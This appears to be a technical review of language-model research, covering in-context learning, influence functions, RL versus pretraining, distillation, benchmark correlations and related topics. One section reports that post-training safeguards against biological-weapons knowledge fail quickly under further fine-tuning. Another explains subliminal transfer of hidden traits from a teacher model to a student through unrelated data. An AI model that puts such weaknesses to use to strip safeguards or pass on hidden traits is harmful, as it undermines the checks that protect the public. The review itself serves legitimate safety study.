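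"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The difference was less than 0.15 (in natural-log units) until models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. In small models made only of attention layers, switching these heads off removed almost all in-context learning.

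The mechanism normally requires at least two layers because one head has to use the output of another. One-layer models never showed the jump, but they did when Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could also use the token before each position. This is strong evidence that the mechanism causes the jump in small models. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two appeared at about the same time, and the team had only about 15 checkpoints per model to judge the timing.

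*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat larger models. It switched off the induction heads of three models as they predicted artificial sequences of tokens. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. All three models are still small by current standards, though, and predicting ordinary text probably depends less on this kind of copying.

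Models trained on entirely different documents can still develop induction heads, because almost any corpus repeats names and phrases within documents. Olsson and colleagues saw the same jump when they trained some of their small models on a different dataset. The length of the training texts may affect when the jump happens. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time a simplified transformer needs to form an induction head grows with the square of the text's length.

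### Which data produce in-context learning

A rare name is likely to occur several times in one document and then not again for thousands of documents. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested whether such bursts matter, using handwritten characters from many alphabets instead of words. Each training sequence contained eight characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth character whose label a transformer had to predict.

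Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In a "bursty" sequence, it could also copy the ninth character's label, because that character had appeared three times among the first eight. Another character appeared three times too, so choosing the most common label wouldn't work. In the other sequences, the characters were chosen at random, so copying rarely helped.

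Chan and colleagues then tested the two strategies separately. To test copying, they used new characters with randomly assigned labels. To test memory, they used familiar characters that hadn't appeared earlier in the sequence.

Models learned to copy only if the training data had both bursts and many characters. Copying improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800. With more characters, each one appears less often and is harder to memorise. Copying also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, or when its drawings varied more.

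When all the characters were equally common, models learned to copy but not to memorise. Language models do both, and skewed word frequencies may be the reason. In many languages, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. With 12,800 characters distributed this way, the ten most common make up about 29% of all occurrences. Models trained on this distribution memorised those ten and could still copy the labels of new characters. Steeper distributions weakened copying. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence by updating a running summary, never did better than chance at copying, so the data alone weren't enough.

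The ability to copy can also disappear with longer training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained the same type of transformer for up to 100 times as long. Copying rose to a peak and then faded as memory slowly replaced it, even though copying was enough to solve every training sequence. The loss kept falling throughout. Adding layers didn't prevent the fading, but moderately skewed frequencies delayed it, and a penalty on large parameters seemed to stop it.

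This could matter for developers who train small models on very large amounts of text. But Olsson and colleagues saw no such decline in their language models. A likely reason is that Singh and colleagues' models could eventually memorise every label, while language models keep encountering unfamiliar names in new documents. Consistent with this, copying faded more slowly when there were more characters to memorise.

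### In-context learning as inference about a hidden topic

Copying can't explain every case. Given "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", a word that isn't in the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain this differently. They assume that every document has a hidden "concept", such as being a biography, which affects all its sentences. Predicting the text well requires working out the concept, and a model can use the same ability on the examples in a prompt:

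P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose that "Marie Curie was" is normally ten times as likely to be followed by her occupation as by her nationality, and that each example in the prompt is five times as likely to appear in a text about nationalities as in one about occupations. After two examples, the odds favour nationality by 5²/10, or 2.5 to 1. After three, they favour it by 12.5 to 1. The examples indicate what kind of answer to give, but the model must have already learned that Curie was Polish.

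Prompts like this are unusual text because biographies don't normally jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal model will still settle on the right concept after enough examples, if the evidence in each example outweighs the misleading effect of the jumps. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory by training small models on artificial documents, each of which followed one of five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt, but not when all the training documents had the same concept or when the prompt used a concept that was absent from training.

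Chan and colleagues' transformers did well on new characters, but the task was still to find a match and copy its label, as in training. The new concepts in Xie and colleagues' experiment were different sets of rules, which may be why the two studies seem to have found opposite results. They also disagree about LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. LSTMs failed at copying labels in Chan and colleagues' experiment, but scored 96% in one version of Xie and colleagues' experiment, where transformers scored between 60% and 85%. This may be because an LSTM's running summary of the text is enough to identify one of five concepts, but isn't a good way to retrieve a particular label.

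The two explanations are compatible, since induction heads could be part of how a transformer works out the concept. Their predictions would differ most on a task unlike anything in the corpus, where a general copying mechanism might help but choosing between familiar concepts wouldn't. Outsiders can't easily run this test on commercial models because they don't know which tasks the training data contain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the concept-based account to large models, but it doesn't settle what they do with a completely new task.

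### Which documents help with facts and which with reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated where reasoning comes from by looking for the pretraining documents that most affected a model's answers. They used influence functions to estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document were deleted and the model retrained. Measuring this directly for millions of documents would take far too much compute.

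An influence function calculates how a little more training on the document would change each parameter, and how those changes would affect the probability of the answer. Suppose this training would raise one parameter by 0.02 and lower another by 0.01. If the log probability of the answer rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and by 1 per unit of the second, the document's influence is 0.02 × 3 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.05. The actual method also corrects for how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and has to approximate this for large models. To check the method, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

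"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2024) studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the maths questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure.

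Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. For maths, a document that helped with one question often helped with others of the same type, even though the numbers were different. Ruis and colleagues mostly didn't find the same overlap for similarly worded questions that needed no reasoning. Many of the documents that helped with maths explained a method. The larger model's 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope for all 20 slope questions, and the smaller model's did for 16.

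This suggests one way that models from different developers could learn the same procedures from different documents. Thousands of web pages explain how to calculate a slope, and a model needs only some of them to learn the procedure. But it can learn when the Beinecke Library opened only from the few pages that give the year.

### Whether reasoning is recall of near-duplicates

A model that seems to reason may just be remembering a very similar problem. Pretraining data often include questions from the tests used to evaluate models, and Ruis and colleagues cite evidence that even reworded copies can affect scores. Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J was better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in its pretraining data, which also suggests that it partly relied on memory.

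Ruis and colleagues found some evidence against this for their own maths questions. They searched part of their sample and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing them weren't among the 500 most influential. The sample was only 2.5 billion tokens, so more influential near-duplicates could have been elsewhere in the corpus. The team thinks this is unlikely, because simple subtraction and multiplication shouldn't depend on such rare documents. Their method also ignored attention layers and fine-tuning. They used only types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and models may rely more on memory for harder ones.

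Random inputs are a better way to rule out near-duplicates. Researchers identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens and then repeating it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so a corpus is extremely unlikely to contain the test sequence. Attention heads that can continue it must be using the prompt.

That test covers copying but not reasoning. Experiments by McCoy and colleagues come closer to testing reasoning. In them, GPT-4 largely failed on uncommon ciphers, but o1-preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning, handled common and rare versions of several tasks about equally well. Whether an answer comes from memory or from a general method seems to depend on both the model and the problem.

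### Adding code to the training data

Influence functions only estimate what would happen if the training data changed, whereas training new models on different data tests this directly. A direct test is useful for code. Ruis and colleagues found that code was overrepresented both among the documents that made correct reasoning more likely and among those that made it less likely, so their results don't show whether adding code helps overall.

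Earlier comparisons were often unfair. In one study, the model trained on text and code had about 42 billion tokens, while the text-only model had about 26.5 billion. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) controlled for this by training five models, each with 374 million parameters, on every mixture it tested. In one set of experiments, each model was trained on 132 billion tokens, of which between 0% and 90% were code. In the other, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of ordinary text, and some were also trained on up to the same amount of code. Comparison models received extra text instead of code.

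Adding code to the pretraining data improved models' results on arithmetic and on some tests of combining familiar parts in new ways. In one such test, models had to turn "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formula that specifies who ate what, even though "hedgehog" had never been the subject of a sentence in the training examples. But more code could make models worse at tasks that depended on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world. When code replaces text, some of this harm may come from training on less text. These models were small, so the best proportion of code for a commercial model could be quite different.

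*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) pretrained models on data generated by simple algorithms and found that different types of data improved different algorithmic skills. Since such data contain no facts about the world, the benefit must come from their structure. This makes it more plausible that training on code helps partly because code is highly structured, whatever the programs are about.

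### Leaving out a field of knowledge

Developers can also remove data to prevent a model from learning something dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, including some harmless biology. It removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared about half of them, so the filter removed only 5% of documents in that stage.

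A standard test with four options per question could overstate what the models knew, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. On this version, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Their performance outside biology wasn't noticeably worse.

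O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained resistant through all 10,000 training steps. The post-training safeguards the team tested were much weaker and failed quickly, even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia text. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models saw in pretraining, so someone with more data and computing power might still succeed.

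The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Removing the documents took away facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so a filtered model with a search tool could still be dangerous. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original test, and a stronger model might work out more of the missing facts from related subjects.

### Models trained on text from before a chosen year

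Some developers have left out everything written after a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a set of Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several others. Some of these, such as ChronoGPT, are for testing forecasts without giving the model knowledge of the future. Others are for studying historical language. Three of the historical projects are:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
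| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Various years from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion Chinese characters | 1840 |

TypewriterLM was trained on old text, which is much scarcer than modern text, so it had only about 7 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Chinchilla made standard. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that it still performs reasonably well on language understanding, so a model doesn't need the modern web for that. They also built a test of 2,344 events to measure the model's knowledge and check whether it stops at the cutoff. In fine-tuning, they limited the example answers to words from historical documents to avoid introducing modern vocabulary.

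*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) measured how well a cutoff worked by comparing its model's loss on Chinese historical records with a modern model's. Its model's loss relative to the modern model's was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For modern general-purpose models, the ratio was about 1. In smaller models, adding later court records to the training data lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The results with and without these records began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records start, which is good evidence that the records caused the change.

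But a high ratio doesn't prove that the corpus is clean. The first version of Liu's corpus effectively ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century material, because the dates in the source collections were unreliable. Liu rebuilt it, and an audit still found text from after 1840 that no test on the model had revealed. This limits how far such models can settle the argument about near-duplicates. A model trained only on text from before 1913 can't have memorised the solution to a problem first published in 1950, but if it solved the problem, researchers would still have to rule out a later document in its corpus.

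## What later training adds and how models copy one another (from 2022)

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones from pretraining more reliably. If pretraining limits what a model can learn to do, models pretrained on similar text should have similar limits, even if companies train them differently afterwards.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

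For mathematics, the model usually writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores each one 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a common method, compares each score with the group's average. If one answer in eight is right, the average is 0.125, so the right answer scores 0.875 above it and the others score 0.125 below. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. If all eight are wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

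A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem gets at least one right answer in a group of eight attempts about 15% of the time. With a one-in-a-million chance, it does so in about one of every 125,000 groups.

If developers set the penalty for moving away from the starting model at a number β times the KL divergence, the best possible result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

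With β = 1/6, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁶, or about 403. A 2% chance of success rises to 89%, but a one-in-a-billion chance rises only to about one in 2.5 million.

### Counting success over many attempts

The usual way to test what a base model can already do is to let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

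pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c that are right, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage.

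The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has only two problems, and RL makes a model much better at one while it stops solving the other:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in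 one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics questions and, leaving out an ambiguous case, for five of six AIME problems. The trend was the same in programming, where passing every test by luck is very hard.

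They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already reach. As further evidence, they found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked only two problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that pass@k is only a proxy for what a base model can reach. Any model would eventually produce a correct proof by chance, so the result depends on how many attempts count as reasonable.

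### When reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

The best-known reply is Nvidia's ProRL project, which ran RL for much longer than usual. Its developers reported gains even on some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. However, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's answers, so the comparison wasn't with a plain base model.

Other replies change the training procedure. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL at different points in training. RL after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 on school mathematics but lowered pass@32, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 as well as pass@1 in three model families, but a teacher helped with the problems at the edge of each model's ability, so the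 new solutions may have come from the teacher.

How a problem is presented also affects what RL adds. On the puzzles Sokoban and Futoshiki, *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) found that ordinary RL didn't raise pass@k above that of the fine-tuned starting model. RL did raise it when the model worked from the current state of the puzzle instead of a list of past moves.

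None of these studies could control everything the models had seen in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) had that control in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* because they trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied RL to easier or harder problems, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

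On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on harder problems. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or much too hard. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the conflicting results, since ordinary mathematics and programming tests cover material that models saw often in pretraining.

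They also varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in a second, unfamiliar context. RL could train the model to solve harder problems in that context when the simple ones made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or none. But 1% of this corpus is 100 million tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. The models were also tiny and trained on only one kind of problem. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that RL can extend what a model solves in a realistic number of attempts, and that pretraining affects the contexts in which it can do so.

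### Why the same training helps some models more

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of 3 billion parameters with identical RL on Countdown, a number puzzle. For example, a player asked to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% and Meta's Llama only 30%.

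Before reinforcement learning (RL), Qwen checked its work, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits written by Anthropic's Claude, and after RL it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, but equally long examples filled with placeholder text didn't help. Further pretraining on web pages selected for the same habits also closed the gap. Llama had needed to learn these habits before RL could strengthen them. *SkillFactory* teaches such habits without a stronger model, by rearranging a model's own answers into training examples.

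Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This suggested that the rewards themselves might hardly matter for some models. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

The proposed explanation involves clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Even random rewards could therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Qwen often reasoned in code, which helped it with mathematics.

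Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a newer test, both rates were zero. When the team used newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. They also found that Qwen's initial score was misleadingly low because a chat format it hadn't learned made its answers worse, so some of the apparent improvement was just adaptation to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a model should at least beat its base model given a few examples in the prompt before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved.

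Contamination probably explains much of the MATH-500 result, but perhaps not all of it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, using checkpoints of OLMo 2. Correct rewards barely improved early checkpoints but did improve later ones. Random rewards began to work only after the model had started training on a final mixture of selected, task-focused text. In one experiment, two checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs, while the earlier one never ended above 9.5%.

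But that later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average. Choosing the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the 80% overstates what random rewards achieve on their own. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before RL reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so base models with the same score can benefit very differently from RL. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still described the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question.

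### What the finished model inherits

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared the internal representations of six open base models from four developers before and after post-training. The study used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's representations. One task was to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, both before and after post-training, but the models' own answers were often much worse. Laubrock scored the answers on a scale where zero means no ability to separate true from false, a negative score means ranking false statements above true ones, and 4.54 is the maximum. Supervised fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's score from 0.80 to 3.36, and the score of Apertus, a Swiss model, from −0.88 to 4.54.

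When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training instead made their answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons, even though probes could separate the two kinds of text. Laubrock found thousands of true-or-false questions in the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but none about authorship. In these tests, post-training mostly changed how a model used information it already had, for better or worse. The tests involved short judgments, so they can't show whether RL creates new ways of solving long mathematics problems.

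In programming, a base model's performance is a good guide to that of its post-trained version. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) ranked ten base models by how well they predicted the decisive actions in attempts to fix software. This ranking had a correlation of 0.964 with the post-trained models' ranking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs. However, ten models is a small sample, and developers who are good at pretraining may also be good at post-training.

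*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) avoids the second problem by comparing separate RL runs that began from the same model. The runs tended to bring improvement on the same problems, even though different groups had carried them out. But the study included only problems that the starting model had solved at least once, so it provides little evidence about new abilities.

A new mathematical proof by a commercial model would also leave the dispute open. If the result is new, the model can't have copied the whole proof from its training text. But outsiders don't know which steps were in that text, and they can't sample the base model thousands of times to see whether it would have found the proof.

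Long proofs also make it hard to separate ability from reliability. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the chance for each step to 99%, the model will succeed 82% of the time. It can then do something the base model practically couldn't, even though the base model could already do each step. The most sensible way to reconcile the two sides is probably that pretraining supplies most of the steps, and RL can make long combinations of them usable.

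Finding those combinations may still be very hard. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, improving greatly on the base model requires exponentially many scored answers in the worst case. In its experiments, rewards for individual steps kept reducing errors after final-answer rewards had stopped helping.

### Distillation and shared ancestry

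Distillation avoids this search because a teacher model supplies answers that the student would rarely produce on its own. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Its pass@k was clearly higher than the base model's at every k they tested, whereas the version trained with RL scored below the base model at large k.

Distillation can also make models alike even if their original corpora had nothing in common. Two students of one teacher both learn to match the same probabilities, including the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher gives a particular wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, two students that match it exactly will both give that answer 81% of the time. Training the students on more of the teacher's text makes them match it more closely but doesn't correct the error.

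This shared ancestry may not be clear from a model's name. DeepSeek also made a smaller distilled Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and six groups, including ProRL's, started their own RL from it. All six resulting models therefore build on Alibaba's pretraining and on training with DeepSeek's answers. Counting them as independent would greatly exaggerate how often separate teams arrive at the same behaviour.

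Copying from closed models is harder to trace. Anyone who can query a chatbot can save its answers and train another model on them, with or without permission. The chatbot's developer may notice suspicious accounts, but similar answers alone don't prove copying, because both models may have learned from the same web pages or public dataset.

### Synthetic data and model-written web pages

Developers can also use another company's model to write part of their training data without trying to copy the whole model. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, for example, a few habits passed from Claude to Llama through written solutions. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic text came from third-party models, so outsiders can't work out what effect those models had.

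Web crawls can bring in model-written text without any such decision. If a share w of a corpus comes from a model with probabilities q, and people with probabilities p wrote the rest, training pulls a new model towards

(1 − w)p + wq

In the cat sentence from the first section, people wrote "mat" half the time, and the overconfident model gave it 80%. If that model wrote a fifth of the examples, the best prediction for "mat" becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 56%. If two developers' crawls include the same model's writing, their models' predictions will both move in this direction, even if their human-written pages are completely different.

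Filtering out such text is difficult. Laubrock measured how often a detector called EditLens rated a random AI text from the German collection as more AI-like than a random human one. It did so 99% of the time for textbook summaries, 73% for newspaper articles and 57% for chat messages cut to 25 words. Guessing would give 50%. The test was somewhat unfair because EditLens had been trained on English. Word-counting classifiers did much better when trained on the same kind of text. But the signs of AI writing varied by genre, and probes trained on newspaper articles mostly ranked human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones. A filter that works well on one part of the web could therefore remove the wrong pages from another.

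### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's outputs may pick up its traits even when those outputs are carefully filtered. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched parameters.

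A simplified model with two parameters shows why. Suppose training gave the teacher a preference for owls by raising the first parameter by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. On a list of numbers, the model's output rises by 2 for each unit of the first parameter and by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output is therefore 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7 higher than the student's. To narrow this gap, a training step moves each of the student's parameters in proportion to its effect on the output, for example by 0.14 and 0.07. Both parameters are now closer to the teacher's, so the student has also picked up some of the preference for owls.

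The same argument works with billions of parameters. Let d be the teacher's small change from the shared starting point, and J the table of slopes that relates parameters to outputs on the training text. The outputs differ by about Jd, and a small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

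d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²

This can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if the text shows no difference, stays where it is. If the teacher's change was a small training step that lowered the loss on some task, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

The argument fails when the teacher and student start from different parameters. The student's first parameter may have nothing to do with owls, and the gap between the outputs reflects every difference between the two models as well as the teacher's new preference. Subliminal learning is therefore a plausible cause of resemblance between models that one company builds from the same base, or between a teacher and student that share an open base model, but a poor explanation for resemblance between rivals that pretrain from separate random parameters. Rivals can still pick up facts, habits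 and mistakes that appear openly in the teacher's text, as Llama did with Claude's problem-solving habits.

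## Why scores on different tests rise together (from 2024)

A language model that beats another at mathematics will usually beat it at programming too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results, compared how pairs of well-known tests ranked the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

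Scores on different tests rise together partly because the comparisons include both old and new models. On one of the tests, the models range from a version of GPT-2 released in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for tests whose models were released over a long period.

### One factor behind many tests

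Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to summarise such patterns. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Suppose four models take two tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Sum | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
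| A | 25 | 15 | 40 | +10 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 80 | −10 |
| C | 55 | 65 | 120 | −10 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 160 | +10 |

Scores on the two tests are equally spread out, so the first component is their sum and the second is their difference. The sum, which measures a model's overall level, accounts for 95% of the variance, or how much the models' scores differ. The difference accounts for the other 5% and shows a model's profile, meaning what it is relatively good at.

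PCA can't explain why the scores rise together, because a large first component mostly just means that the tests are correlated. If k tests have equal variance and every pair has correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With eight tests and a correlation of 0.77, that share is 80%.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied PCA to the scores of 77 base models on eight tests. The first component, a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component mainly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

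The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way. Within a family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

S is the component, C is the computing power, and θ and ν differ between families because some developers train more capable models with the same computing power. The fit was close, with R² above 0.9.

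Ruan and colleagues then used S to predict scores on more complex tests. With a single component, the formula is

ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ α + βS

where p is the score as a fraction of the maximum. If α is −6 and β is 2, p is 2% when S is 1, 12% when S is 2, 50% when S is 3 and 88% when S is 4. A steady rise in S can therefore look like a sudden new ability. With a formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tests in which a model carries out tasks over many steps.

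Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) ran a similar analysis on newer data, using only tests created in 2023 or later. The first component gave every test a positive weight but explained only about half the variance, probably because the tests were more varied and included video and computer use. The figure is rough, because many models lacked scores on some tests and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models.

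The second component was high for models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". This component was barely larger than one would expect in random data, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on programming agents.

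The number of factors varies between studies. Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of the variation on two leaderboards, while Burnell and colleagues found three factors on a different set of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests.

### What the common factor could be

Computing power could make scores rise together even if models had no general ability. Michaud and colleagues proposed that every skill is separate, but that models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model would then have all of a smaller model's skills and more, so it would do at least as well on almost any test. Within each model family, scores closely track computing power, which supports this explanation. But families differ in how much they gain from the same computing power, so computing power can't be the only cause.

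Developers' choices could also produce a common factor. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same test scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of that work at once because customers want models that do many things.

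Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming agents didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although developers might buy such data even if the skills models learned from it transferred well to other tasks. A better test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual task, but outsiders would struggle to choose one because they don't know what the models were trained on.

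Calling the factor an "ability" may also overstate what it measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that it measures a tendency to get high scores on tests, which is related to capability but isn't the same thing. The accurate prediction for GPT-4 shows that the factor extends beyond the tests used to calculate it, but any of these explanations would fit that result as long as high scores on the newer tests depended on the same things. To separate the causes, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect.

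### Changing the data and changing the design

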